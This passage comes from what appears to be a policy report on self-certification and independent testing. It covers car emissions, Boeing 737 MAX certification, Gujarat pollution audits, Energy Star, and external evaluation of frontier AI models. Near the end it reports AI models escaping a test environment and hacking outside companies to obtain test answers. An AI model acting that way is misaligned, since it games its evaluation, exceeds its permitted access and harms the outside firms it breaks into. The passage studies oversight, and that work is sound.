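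A new car that passes may also get dirtier as its catalyst wears out. In Switzerland in 2023, older diesels emitted more than similar cars had in the earlier campaigns, and Yang and colleagues suggest that wear may be responsible. This evidence is weak, because the instrument also gave unusually high readings for electric and hybrid cars in the same campaign, so it may have overstated emissions from all cars.

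Owners can also raise their cars' emissions by having a garage remove the particle filter or disable the urea system to avoid an expensive repair. No test of a new model can detect that. The Commission has proposed that countries use remote sensing to screen at least 30% of their registered vehicles and then inspect the suspicious ones. A diesel emitting ten times the limit would stand out even in Krakow, but remote sensing might miss one emitting twice the limit.

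An ICCT review of diesels built before the on-road test found extreme nitrogen oxide emissions in about 42% of roughly 1,400 official tests. The ICCT considers a prohibited defeat device almost certain at that level. The on-road test did nothing about these older cars, so recalls and the courts matter most for them.

### Monitors inside the car

Euro 7, the EU's next set of rules, has applied to newly approved models since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later, according to The Portugal Brief's *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles* (2026). It covers particles from brakes and tyres as well as exhaust. It also requires on-board monitoring, which checks a car's exhaust emissions during ordinary driving and records when they are too high, and it requires carmakers to protect emission controls against tampering.

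In principle, a monitor addresses each of the weaknesses above. It keeps working on mountain roads, in winter and after 150,000 kilometres, and it can detect when someone has disabled the urea system. It raises the chance of a check, p, from a few percent to nearly 100%.

But the carmaker supplies the monitor, so d now depends on whether the monitor is accurate and has not been rigged. A company willing to write software that recognises a test could also write software that under-reports emissions. Regulators would need to check the monitors' readings on a random sample of cars against measurements from portable equipment, or from roadside instruments sensitive enough for modern diesels.

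Fuel meters offer a model for this. Carmakers must demonstrate the meters' accuracy at approval and in later production checks, and outsiders can compare the readings with drivers' fuel receipts. Under Euro 7, cars must also send their fuel data wirelessly to the manufacturer, which should give regulators more data sooner, though it passes through the carmaker's computers first. Countries have collected readings themselves since 2023. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers about 9 million cars, with data from 22 countries and 58 manufacturers. If a company's own reports consistently showed lower fuel use than the readings countries took from the same car models, regulators would have reason to investigate that company's data.

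## What happens when an aircraft maker's staff certify its aircraft?

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees make most of the official findings. European car regulators also rely on manufacturers for much of their data, but the officials who approve a car don't work for the company that built it. Four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to an inspector general's figure in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Such delegated certification drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

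### Boeing's employees, the FAA's authority

Under Organization Designation Authorization, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets members of a company's authorised unit review a design or a test report and find that it meets an FAA requirement. According to the FAA (2005) rule that created the programme, they are legally distinct from their employer while they do this work. The FAA can withdraw the authority at any time, for any reason. But Boeing pays the members of its unit and still employs them after the project ends.

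The FAA supervises the unit through an office dedicated to Boeing. The office decides which findings to keep for its own engineers and audits the unit's work on the rest. In 2019 it had 45 staff, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, or about one for every 60 members of Boeing's unit. The inspector general had earlier found that the FAA's oversight of such units often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

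In 2005 the FAA denied that the programme introduced "any type of self-certification". That is legally correct. A carmaker certifies its cars on its own behalf, but Boeing's unit acts under the FAA's authority, and the FAA itself approves new aircraft types. How much the programme differs from self-certification in practice depends on how closely the FAA checks the unit's work.

Every airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the particular aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing's staff can help with type certification and, when the FAA allows it, issue airworthiness certificates. The 737 MAX had a design flaw, so an inspector could have checked each aircraft perfectly against the approved design and still certified it as safe.

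### The case for delegation

The US government has used private individuals to inspect aircraft since at least 1927. A 1993 audit found that the FAA's certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years. The FAA would have to make its Boeing office more than 30 times larger to replace Boeing's unit person for person, and the new staff would have to know the aircraft as well as its designers do. Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work, and JATR did not object to the practice. If company staff handle familiar, low-risk parts, the government's engineers have more time for new and dangerous ones.

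Supporters also point to the safety record. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death. Flying can therefore be very safe under extensive delegation, but this doesn't show that delegation is harmless, because pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also keep passengers safe, and a flaw in a new design may take years to cause an accident. The record also leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines. The FAA's acting head cited the record to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the second crash.

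Unions representing air traffic controllers and aviation safety staff opposed the programme when the FAA proposed it, and several commenters wanted the agency to hire more inspectors instead. Their concern about scale was reasonable, but the share of work that the FAA delegates is a poor measure of risk, because a finding about a seat and a finding about the flight controls may each count as one activity. The FAA could safely delegate 94% of activities if it kept the riskiest 6%.

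### How the flight-control software changed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

Boeing originally needed MCAS for manoeuvres at high speed. During flight tests, the company found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed when approaching a stall (the point at which the wings lose lift). In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed.

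MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia, and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight five months later.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. By then MCAS, moving the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, would have moved it about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

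The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, in which pilots know a fault is coming. JATR found no studies that supported it. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found much slower reactions, even to some events they expected.

### What the FAA's engineers did not learn

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, raising Boeing's share from 32% to 87%. The FAA initially kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those too. The delegation programme was supposed to free the FAA to examine new and safety-critical features, and MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that existing regulations had not anticipated.

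Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing's description of it was scattered across several documents, and separate groups within the FAA each received only part of the information. Boeing did not update its certification plans to cover the low-speed version. It also submitted its failure analysis too late for the FAA to influence the design, and the analysis was in a summary that left out important assumptions.

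Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign, which had made MCAS more powerful, until after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

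The Department of Transportation inspector general's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, reached similar conclusions. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the auditors found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, partly because its guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft was inadequate. They also found weaknesses in how the FAA managed Boeing's unit.

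### Pressure on the authorised staff

In November 2016, near the end of the certification work, Boeing surveyed the employees who were authorised to act for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, and perceived pressure doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding. Still, 39% is high for a system that depends on employees being willing to overrule their employer.

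JATR also saw signs of undue pressure, and found that Boeing's procedures discouraged direct contact with the FAA. A unit member with a problem had to try to resolve it inside the unit first. Members could call FAA engineers only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, documented four matters on which authorised employees did not inform the FAA or, in the first case, apparently did not:

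- In 2013 an authorised employee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's minutes warned that calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".
- Four authorised employees knew about the test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data.
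- In 2017 and 2018 an authorised employee knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft in which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work.

The plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system resembles gaming, because it was meant to reduce scrutiny without making the software safer. But not every case broke the FAA's rules. The committee noted that in some cases, employees had no duty to pass on what they knew.

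Authorised employees identified the fatal weakness in time. Besides the concerns raised in 2016, one employee had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Delegation had let knowledgeable people spot the problem, as its supporters said it would, but the warnings stayed inside the company, which would have had to pay for a redesign.

The FAA had already tried to address this conflict. In a 2015 settlement of several enforcement cases, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company. This change had not removed the pressure by the time of the survey, less than a year after the settlement took effect.

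### How much was delegation to blame?

Some of the problems in certifying the 737 MAX did not come from delegation. If the FAA had kept every decision about MCAS, its engineers would still have received the same scattered documents, and the same FAA guidance would have led them to expect pilots to react quickly. The FAA's rules also allowed Boeing to certify the aircraft as a modification of a design first approved in 1967, so nobody had to analyse how all the changes worked together across the whole aircraft.

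Ending delegation would not have made Boeing's engineers more likely to speak up. The employees who kept their concerns inside the company were authorised to act for the FAA. Without that authorisation, they would have been ordinary Boeing staff, with even less reason to contact the agency.

Delegation did harm because the FAA used these employees in place of its own engineers. An FAA engineer reviewing the failure analysis could have asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and refused to approve the system without a good answer. JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It made that judgment in hindsight, but the judgment is plausible because a Boeing employee had asked the same question in 2015.

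On this evidence, poor disclosure and wrong assumptions contributed more to the danger than delegation did, but delegation made it less likely that anyone outside Boeing would notice the danger. JATR likewise concluded that extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays adequately involved.

More government involvement would not have been a complete safeguard either. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA staff survey, 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. They may have had a professional interest in keeping more of the work, but they also saw the results of delegation first-hand.

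### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

The U.S. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which kept delegation but restricted it. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command, as MCAS did. Before the FAA delegates findings about a critical system, it must normally review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA must also approve each member of a company's unit, and supervisors at airliner manufacturers may not interfere with the members' work.

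The disclosure duty addresses the 737 MAX's problems most directly. It still depends on the manufacturer's honesty, as did the rule that required Volkswagen to list its software, but it gives the FAA a clearer case against a company that conceals a system. The review of assumptions gives FAA engineers a reason to ask about pilots' reaction times early.

In 2021 the inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA had set up a central office for delegated organisations in 2019, and in April 2021 it made the office report directly to the agency's head of aviation safety, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*.

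The Act also gave the FAA 30 days to convene an expert panel on delegation at airliner manufacturers. The FAA appointed the panel in January 2023, about two years late. It included people from NASA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers with delegated authority. The panel examined Boeing's record from 2009 to February 2024 and called the way Boeing had put its safety culture into practice "inadequate and confusing", according to Aviation News' *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*.

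The panel found that Boeing had made some progress on independence by reorganising the management of its unit, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with members or retaliate against them. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first, according to an extract in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The panel concluded that this risk affected how well members did their delegated work.

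A separate reporting line offers limited protection to an engineer whose pay still depends on the company. The next section covers experiments in which auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

### Taking turns to inspect aircraft

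The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, after the crashes, and for new 787s in 2022, because of production problems. From 29 September 2025, it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks, according to the FAA (2025).

On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could resume issuing all of these airworthiness certificates from 20 July. The FAA (2026) said that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. The decision covers the final sign-off of individual aircraft and doesn't let Boeing approve its own designs, as the magazine Airways pointed out.

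Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the two sets of inspectors, because both saw aircraft from the same production lines in the same months. A gradual improvement in quality would have affected both groups' results about equally. If the FAA had instead compared Boeing's results in 2026 with its own from 2024, changes in the factory might have explained any difference.

However, Boeing knew in advance whether its own staff or the FAA would be inspecting in a given week. If it had some control over when an aircraft was ready for its final check, it could have scheduled doubtful aircraft for its own weeks. There is no evidence that it did this, but randomly choosing who would inspect each aircraft shortly before the inspection would have prevented it. Boeing also knew that the FAA would use the results to decide whether to restore Boeing's full authority, so its inspectors had an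 unusually strong reason to be thorough. They have less reason now that Boeing has that authority, although the FAA can take it away again.

The FAA's and Boeing's inspectors also examined different aircraft, so the comparison can't separate the quality of the aircraft from the quality of the inspection. If both recorded about ten faults per aircraft, they may have been equally careful, or Boeing's inspectors may have missed more faults on aircraft that had more to find. The factory could also have prepared aircraft more carefully for the weeks when the FAA inspected them.

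Rare but serious faults also make it hard to compare the FAA's inspectors with Boeing's. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that in the past year the FAA has gradually raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47. If Boeing delivered 40 a month, each side would have inspected about 160 in eight months. Suppose 5% had a serious fault, and the FAA's inspectors found every one while Boeing's missed half. The FAA would record about eight and Boeing about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison would have been much more informative about minor faults, if those were common.

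The announcement contains no counts, and it is unclear whether the FAA has published any elsewhere. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many aircraft each side inspected, what counted as a finding or how similar "comparable" results were. The arrangement ran for nearly ten months, but the FAA cited only eight and didn't explain why.

The FAA's other argument for restoring Boeing's authority was that FAA inspectors could spend more time on earlier stages of production. An accident supports this argument. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, although the FAA had been issuing every 737 MAX certificate since 2019. The final check had missed the fault, perhaps because the cabin interior hides many parts of a finished aircraft. An inspector watching the assembly would have had a better chance of seeing it.

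The FAA could still measure how well Boeing's inspectors find faults by re-inspecting a random sample of the aircraft they have checked, without telling them in advance which ones. Suppose Boeing's inspectors record 40 faults on the sampled aircraft and the FAA's inspectors, who haven't seen that list, record 36. If 30 faults are on both lists, Boeing's inspectors caught 30 of the FAA's 36, or 83%, which is a direct estimate of d, the chance that a check detects a problem. The overlap also suggests a total of about 48 faults (40 × 36 ÷ 30), of which both teams missed two. The true number would be higher if some faults were hard for either team to find, so the FAA would still need inspectors on the assembly line.

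## Does paying and choosing the tester differently make test results more honest?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made audits of polluting factories more honest by changing who chose and paid the auditors and adding checks on their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. But the experiment couldn't show which of the changes mattered most, and the state later left one of them out.

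Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's heavily polluting plants to send a yearly emissions audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant originally hired and paid its own auditor, much as European carmakers hire technical services. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and sample the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Two rules were meant to keep auditors honest. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

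Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, although the visits and laboratory work for a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements and made up the readings.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the board, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

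Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. In the second year, the fund based pay on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

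Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. They didn't warn the auditors or give the board the results, so these checks show how auditors behaved when they didn't expect to be checked.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
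| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The first two rows cover all the pollutants and come from the study's statistical estimates. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system seem to have favoured this range because figures in it showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that the auditors hadn't measured them at all.

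These figures also give a rough estimate of d, the chance of detection. Under the old system, 44% of readings broke the limit, but auditors reported only 15% as doing so, or about a third of the violations. Under the new system they reported 33% out of 38%, or about 86% of the violations. (This assumes that auditors rarely reported a clean reading as a dirty one.)

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for the kinds of plants that filed barely changed the effect on reports of compliance.

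### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution.

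The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

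The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought these readings were genuine, since those plants had records of violations. They tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but those figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

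### Which part of the package did the work?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing every combination of the four parts would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few to give clear answers.

When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may have had their own effect, because auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise back-check. Extra income alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money in both.

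Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform needed the others. Their experiment didn't test this, but their reasoning is sensible. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and invent the readings. If somebody checks their work but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking real measurements, assigning auditors at random won't produce them.

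### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the court's permission and took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. The board hadn't introduced the on-site back-checks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the study. Board officials read the audit reports themselves instead. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later.

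Reading a report can reveal missing figures or an implausible pattern, but it can't show whether anyone took the sample. If the researchers are right that the parts depend on each other, Gujarat may have lost much of the benefit. An auditor no longer has to please a plant to get hired again, but can still take a bribe or save money by not measuring. It is unclear how accurate the audits have been since 2015. *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (CAG, 2022), a report by India's national auditor, found that the audit reports didn't assess how polluting an industry could be and that the public couldn't see the environmental information.

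The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations on versions of the scheme but changed nothing, partly because they had no third-party auditors to reform. No published study seems to have replicated the full package, so the evidence for it still comes from one experiment in two industrial regions.

India adopted part of the idea nationally in August 2025. Rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors to projects and forbid auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit. But another clause lets auditors accept audits assigned by the project's owner, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also create an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't mention repeating their measurements. Experts quoted in Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring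 efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) said the scheme's integrity would depend on the auditors' independence.

### Why more government inspections did less

If auditors are unreliable, a regulator could send its own inspectors more often. The same four economists tried this in Gujarat alongside the audit experiment. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random, but the plants complied only slightly more (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

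The economists argue that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. The board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, and the random inspections found fewer of them. The extra visits therefore raised p, the chance of a check, mostly for plants that faced only a small penalty if caught.

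The economists used the data to build a model of how the board chose plants. In its simulations, inspections the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That result depends on the model as well as the experiment. The economists also concluded from the model that the board had poor information about which plants were dirtiest, so more accurate monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

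The success of random back-checks in the audit experiment doesn't conflict with this, because auditors were in a different position from plants. Suppose an auditor makes three visits to each of ten plants and colleges re-check 20% of the visits. The chance that none of the 30 visits gets a re-check is about 0.1% (0.8^30). An auditor who regularly invents readings is almost certain to be caught at least once, even though any single visit is unlikely to be re-checked. Random checks are therefore an efficient way to supervise testers who do the same job many times.

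### Testers who compete for customers

Several US states license private garages to test the exhaust of cars already in use, and drivers choose which garage to visit. Drivers want to pass, so garages that want repeat business have a reason to pass them. Thomas Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) found from California inspection records that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Drivers also tended to avoid stations that failed many other people.

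Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013). Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose a customer after failing their car. Competition was not randomly assigned, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the pattern, but the risk of losing customers gives stations a reason to be lenient.

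New York restricted what stations could charge, which left them fewer ways to compete other than by being lenient. A regulator that fixes testers' fees but still lets customers choose the tester could make leniency worse. Gujarat combined a fixed fee with random assignment of auditors to plants, so an auditor couldn't win extra business by going easy on a plant.

Factory audits give some evidence that who pays affects the results. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. Factories with fewer violations may have been more willing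 to pay for their own audits, so the difference isn't proof of bias. The effect of training shows that some auditors miss problems they would have been willing to report.

Similar conflicts arise in finance, where the tester is often a large company with a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency appeared to have more business at stake. Reputation can still help, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat's old audit market, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But most auditors there still reported inaccurately, so the higher fees were evidently too small a reward.

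### Fake products and the Energy Star label

A tester with a conflict of interest may still be better than none. Until 2011, Energy Star, a US government label for efficient products, let manufacturers certify the energy use of most types of product themselves. GAO, Congress's watchdog, tested the programme's controls by inventing four companies and submitting 20 fake products. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), the programme approved 15, rejected two and hadn't responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

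The approved products included an alarm clock powered by gasoline and an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Officials said that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because an automated system processed applications and the clock's energy figures looked plausible.

Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials contacted the outside body about a fan, learned that it had never tested the fan, and rejected the product. The programme also rejected a light bulb because of a similar requirement. But officials accepted an email from the fake company as proof that the air cleaner met the standard. The application for the fourth product, a string of lights, got no answer. The programme rejected none of the 16 products that needed no outside verification.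 The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a third-party requirement works only if someone contacts the third party.

GAO tested how easily a fraudster could get the label, not how many real products with the label met the standard. In 2009 the EPA's inspector general had tested 60 labelled products, and all but one met it. Unlike GAO's invented companies, established manufacturers had brands to protect and competitors who tested their products. Self-certification may therefore have worked fairly well for well-known firms while leaving the programme open to anyone who wanted to cheat.

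Since 2011, a product has needed testing by a recognised laboratory and certification by an independent body before it can carry the label. Certifiers must also re-test at least 10% of the models they cover each year. These rules would stop most of GAO's fake products, because a laboratory can't test a product that doesn't exist. But manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, which is the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

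The EPA has since removed the label from products that failed re-tests, so failing has consequences, but it is unclear whether cheating became rarer. If nearly all labelled products already met the standard in 2009, later re-tests would be unlikely to show much improvement. Manufacturers can also fool an outside laboratory, as Volkswagen fooled the EPA's. GAO noted earlier findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy tests.

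### How far do these results transfer?

The Gujarat plants were small, with less than about $2 million in capital investment each, and dozens of firms could audit them. Random assignment is harder when few testers have the skills or equipment, or when a tester needs months to understand a product. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping assigned auditors for more than a year when learning a client's business is expensive. That would save money, but the factory audits suggest that familiarity may make auditors more lenient.

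The stakes were also low. At a textile plant, the 45,000-rupee fee left an auditor a profit of perhaps 5,000 rupees, or $100. An auditor with 15 such plants would lose about $1,500 in yearly profit if the board struck it off, and a plant could have offered a bribe larger than that. A carmaker trying to save €30 million could offer a tester far more, including future work in another part of the business. In such cases, testers need to have more to lose, such as a valuable licence or their freedom. Regulators would also have to restrict other business between the tester and the firm, because paying the test fee centrally doesn't help much if the firm can hire the same tester as a consultant the next year.

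Measurement was fairly easy in Gujarat. Auditors and back-checkers used the same standard methods at the same outlets, so a large, repeated gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Honest testers might often disagree when judging pilots' reactions or an AI model's abilities, and then a back-check can't easily show whether a gap comes from dishonesty or from the difficulty of measuring. In those cases, paying testers for agreeing with the back-check could lead them to report whatever they expect the second tester to find.

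Making auditors independent also does little to stop plants from gaming the test. Auditors in both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day, get a clean reading from an honest auditor, and then return to normal. Back-checkers could catch this because they came unannounced, but a large gap between the two readings would have cut the auditor's pay rather than penalizing the plant.

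## Who tests frontier AI models today, and with what powers?

Developers run most tests of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) themselves. Most outside testing happens because a developer has agreed to it, and developers choose the testers and largely set the terms. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator could assign auditors to factories because a court order had made the audits compulsory. The European Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model and evaluate it, but the United States and Britain rely mainly on voluntary access.

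### The developers' own tests

Developers generally follow a two-step process, according to the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. They first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer pays for this work, picks the tests and publishes the results, usually in a document called a system card.

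This resembles American self-certification of car safety, except that the developer also sets the thresholds and can revise them.

The public also depends on developers to report incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered either incident. This claim is too strong for the OpenAI incident, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, but it fits the Anthropic incident better, because nobody detected those break-ins when they happened.

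### Government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release by agreement with the developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, that it had worked with both bodies and with private testers. It said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release.

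The institutes are publicly funded and have their own experts, so they don't need a developer's repeat business. But they rely on its cooperation, and a developer that disliked their findings could offer less access next time. Outside testers in general have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model before release.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking for a month of access to advanced models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government gets up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. A consultant quoted by PPC Land said Trump delayed signing the draft after industry objections, including from David Sacks, a venture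 capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

### METR's work at Anthropic

The best-known private assessor is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In early 2026 it ran a pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies that build them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering.

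For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. In October, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A METR team would get "employee-like access", and METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

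METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had been redacted and say whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information that could help rival developers move faster.

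METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagrees with Anthropic. It accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

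METR found this by reading the private report, and repeating Anthropic's published tests might well not have revealed it. Outsiders can't follow METR's reasoning because of the redactions, so they have to trust its judgement. Trusting METR is still better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR has less reason to understate the speed-up.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

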